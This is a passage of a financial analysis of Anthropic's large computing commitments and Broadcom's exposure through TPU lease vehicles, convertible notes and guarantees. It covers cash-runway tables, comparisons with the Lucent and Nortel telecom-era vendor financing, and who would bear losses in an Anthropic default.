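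Anthropic could manage if its revenue stayed flat, but money would be tight. It spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, and the same budget would leave $6.1 billion a quarter after it paid for the TPUs. If the new chips let it drop the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, its other computing would cost $4.9 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion would have to cover housing and powering the TPUs. For 3.5 gigawatts, that would roughly pay for wholesale electricity and the interest on the buildings, but not for repaying the builders' debt.

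If revenue halved, Anthropic couldn't pay the TPU rent from sales, let alone Amazon or SpaceX. It could give Broadcom convertible notes instead of cash for the rent while the note facility stayed open, but its other suppliers would still want cash.

### How long the cash would last

Anthropic has a large reserve against such a fall. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Its IPO raised $79.4 billion before bank fees, from 956.4 million new shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Together these come to about $226 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has spent since September.

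The next table compares this reserve with the full $895.4 billion of commitments, not just the TPU lease. It assumes that revenue changes on 1 October 2026 and then stays constant, that other cash costs remain $4.6 billion a quarter, and that Anthropic signs no new commitments and raises no more money. It spreads the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 evenly, at about $116 billion a year.

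| Annual revenue | Cash flow in the first year | Annual cash flow after that | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $136 billion (doubled) | +$47 billion | +$1 billion | Not by 2030 |
| $68 billion (flat) | −$20 billion | −$67 billion | Late 2030 |
| $34 billion (halved) | −$54 billion | −$101 billion | Mid-2029 |

Anthropic therefore has to double its revenue and sustain that level to cover existing commitments without using its reserve. To return computing costs to 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times the current rate.

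The dates in the table are rough. The money would last longer if payments rose gradually instead of jumping in late 2027, or if Anthropic canceled some of the contracts that allow cancellation. But a crisis would probably come before the money ran out, because suppliers and lenders would see the reserve shrinking. They might demand deposits or refuse new credit while Anthropic still had tens of billions of dollars in the bank.

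### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Critics of AI financing worry that suppliers are creating demand for their own products. Broadcom accepts a note in place of rent, Anthropic gets chips, and Broadcom's sales rise. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, calls the relationship a prime example of the "reciprocal spending" that troubles Wall Street sceptics.

The two critics named in that story make narrower points. Robert Leitao worries that so much of the financing depends on two AI companies. Jay Goldberg points to competition between suppliers. If he is right that Broadcom has to follow Nvidia, Broadcom is lending partly to avoid losing sales to a richer rival, and may accept risks it would refuse in a calmer market.

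Supplier financing isn't a problem in itself. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines buy planes. It becomes dangerous when a supplier mistakes sales funded by its own loans for independent demand, orders more parts, and then lends more to keep sales growing. Outsiders may also find it hard to see how much of a company's growth depends on its own lending. To describe Anthropic's first TPU vehicle, Cape Fear Advisors had to draw on filings by four other companies.

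### Lucent, Nortel and Nvidia

The usual warning comes from the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, lent new phone and internet companies money to buy its products. By late 2000 it had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. It had agreed to lend one customer, WinStar, up to $2 billion. When Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, WinStar filed for bankruptcy. Nortel, a Canadian competitor, also lent to its customers.

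Revenue at both manufacturers fell by more than half within two years, mainly because spending collapsed across the industry, including among customers that had never borrowed from them. The loans made the damage worse because the manufacturers lost money on old sales just as new orders fell sharply.

Broadcom has promised more relative to its size than Lucent did. The $42 billion note facility equals about 35% of Broadcom's annual revenue, based on its latest quarter, and Broadcom's guarantees to the two vehicles equal another 61%. Most of Lucent's support was spread across many small companies, whereas all of Broadcom's depends on one company, Anthropic.

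Anthropic is a much stronger customer than WinStar was. Many of the new phone companies built networks before they had users, and much of the fibre they laid sat unused for years. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. But its equipment loses value faster than fibre, which is worse for Broadcom's lenders. Fibre in the ground stays useful for decades, so it could still be used when demand returned, while a TPU that sits idle for three years loses most of its value.

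Nvidia is the closer comparison, and it has supported customers in several ways. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The same month it signed a contract with the cloud company CoreWeave, initially worth $6.3 billion, that obliges Nvidia to buy capacity CoreWeave can't sell to others. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

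Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shares carries a different risk from Broadcom's guarantees. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose the money it had already put in, but wouldn't owe more. Broadcom hasn't paid anything on its guarantees, and would have to find the cash after a default, when its own sales were probably falling. Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave is more like Broadcom's guarantees, but much smaller.

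### How well the replies hold up

Anthropic's defenders can argue first that it has paying customers and doesn't survive only on suppliers' credit. Anthropic hadn't borrowed any of Broadcom's loan, so none of the $17 billion in quarterly revenue came from it. Downing reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, more than five times the computing cost of serving customers.

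This is a good answer for 2026 but a weaker one for 2028. Most of the remaining computing went to research, which earns money only if the next models sell. Usage charges brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers can cut their usage at any time. Some of that revenue comes from the large cloud companies that supply and invest in Anthropic. The TPU lease depends on customers Anthropic doesn't have yet, as the phone companies' deals did.

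Another reply is that outside investors checked the risks for themselves. Epoch AI stresses that investors put $4.5 billion into the junior notes of the June vehicle with no protection from Broadcom. In October, Blackstone committed to the second-lien debt, which totals about $19.5 billion, on similar terms. These lenders don't sell chips, and they would lose heavily if they had misjudged Anthropic.

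But investors took only about a quarter of the two vehicles' $97.5 billion of debt (about $24 billion) without Broadcom's support. Those who lent the rest were judging Broadcom's ability to pay as much as Anthropic's. Outside lenders were no safeguard in 2000 either, when banks and bond investors put far more money into phone companies than equipment makers did, and lost much of it. The 8.5% interest on the June junior notes is better evidence, and suggests that investors saw a real but not high chance of default.

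The third protection against loss is the chips, which a new tenant could rent. Google is the obvious candidate. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying two years into the June lease, and Broadcom took over the rent of about $8 billion a year. If Google paid 60% of that for the remaining three years, Broadcom would lose about $9.6 billion. It would pay a similar amount if it instead sold the racks after they had lost half their value each year.

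Whether Google would pay 60% depends on why Anthropic failed. If customers had moved to Google's Gemini models, Google would need more chips and might pay nearly full rent. In a general slump, Google would have spare chips of its own, so the collateral would be worth least when lenders were most likely to need it.

### Who loses in a default

Anthropic's shareholders would lose money before any missed payment, because the share price would fall as soon as investors began to doubt that the company could pay its rent. Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in the IPO, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Amazon would also have to write down its stake.

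If Anthropic went bankrupt, its shareholders would be last in line for its assets. A bankrupt American company can usually choose which leases to keep, if it makes up the missed payments on them. Anthropic needs chips to earn revenue, so it would probably keep cheap leases on modern chips and reject leases with rents above the market price. Its oldest TPUs would be the most likely to go back to their owners.

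The table lists who would bear the losses on rejected leases. The amounts are maximums, before any money from selling or re-leasing the equipment.

| Who | Amount at risk | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the June vehicle | About $0.8 billion | Nothing |
| June junior investors | $4.5 billion | The racks, after senior investors |
| October second-lien lenders | About $19.5 billion | The equipment, after first-lien lenders |
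| June senior investors | $30 billion | The racks, then up to $29 billion from Broadcom |
| October first-lien lenders | About $43.5 billion | The equipment, then support of the same amount from Broadcom |
| Lenders to the Fluidstack buildings | $15.2 billion | The buildings, and Google's support for part of the rent |

Two earlier examples show how the loss might divide. In one, the June vehicle owed $30 billion and its racks sold for $15 billion. In the other, the October vehicle owed $63 billion and its equipment sold for $30 billion. If both happened, lenders would be short $48 billion. Broadcom would pay $24 billion of that, and investors would lose the other $24 billion, nearly all of it on junior and second-lien debt.

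A smaller fall in chip prices might cost Broadcom nothing on the October vehicle, because the second-lien lenders take losses first. Those lenders therefore have a reason to study Anthropic's finances carefully.

If Anthropic defaulted, Google might have to cover Fluidstack's rent, its shares in Anthropic would lose value, and it would lose a cloud customer that had promised at least $121.3 billion. But it could end up with cheap TPUs in finished buildings and one fewer competitor. Google is probably better placed than Broadcom to get through a default, because it can use the equipment itself.

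### Broadcom's total exposure

The largest figure for Broadcom's exposure is about $114.5 billion, the sum of the $42 billion note facility and guarantees of $29 billion and about $43.5 billion. This total is a poor estimate of what Broadcom could lose.

The three amounts won't peak at the same time. Anthropic may never issue all the notes. Broadcom's June guarantee should be largest around the second half of 2027, when the last racks have arrived, and then shrink as Anthropic pays rent. The October vehicle only starts taking deliveries in 2027. If it reached its full size a year after the June vehicle did, Broadcom's guarantees would total about $68 billion at that point instead of $72.5 billion.

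The notes and guarantees may also cover the same rent. In the June vehicle's first full quarter, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion, of which $1.5 billion would repay debt. If Broadcom accepted a note and paid that rent itself, the note would add $2 billion to its exposure, but its guarantee would fall by about $1.3 billion because the vehicle would owe its lenders less. Adding the maximum exposure from the notes to the maximum from the guarantees therefore counts that $1.3 billion twice. The overlap may be zero, because it is unclear whether the notes can be used to pay this vehicle's rent.

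The guarantee figures are also based on the equipment being worthless, and the note figure on Anthropic repaying nothing. In a more moderate case, Broadcom would take the $24 billion guarantee loss and hold $25 billion in notes that Anthropic had used to cover a year of TPU rent. If Broadcom recovered half of the $25 billion, its total loss would be about $36.5 billion.

Broadcom could pay that over time. Its free cash flow was $13.7 billion in the quarter to August. At that rate, it would generate $36.5 billion in about eight months and the full $114.5 billion in just over two years. It couldn't pay either sum immediately from cash on hand unless its cash has grown a lot since the end of fiscal 2025, when it held about $16 billion.

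A default by Anthropic would also reduce Broadcom's cash flow. Anthropic may provide more than a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2027, and a default would stop most of its orders. If Broadcom's free cash flow fell by a third, covering the $36.5 billion would take a year instead of eight months.

*브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다"* (김, 2026) reports that Wall Street analysts see limited risk in Broadcom's guarantee of up to $43 billion. That view is fair for the October guarantee alone. Even the maximum is less than ten months of Broadcom's free cash flow, and Broadcom would pay it only if the equipment became worthless. Moody's warning about repeated deals is harder to dismiss, because financing another $300 billion of chips at the October ratio would add more than $200 billion of guarantees.

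The $114.5 billion also excludes some risks. Broadcom has promised to buy $128.1 billion of parts and services, many of them for chips that Anthropic is due to take. It is probably also still the lessor for about half of the $125.2 billion lease. If Anthropic defaulted before outside investors took over the racks in that half, Broadcom would bear the first losses, because there would be no junior lender to absorb them.
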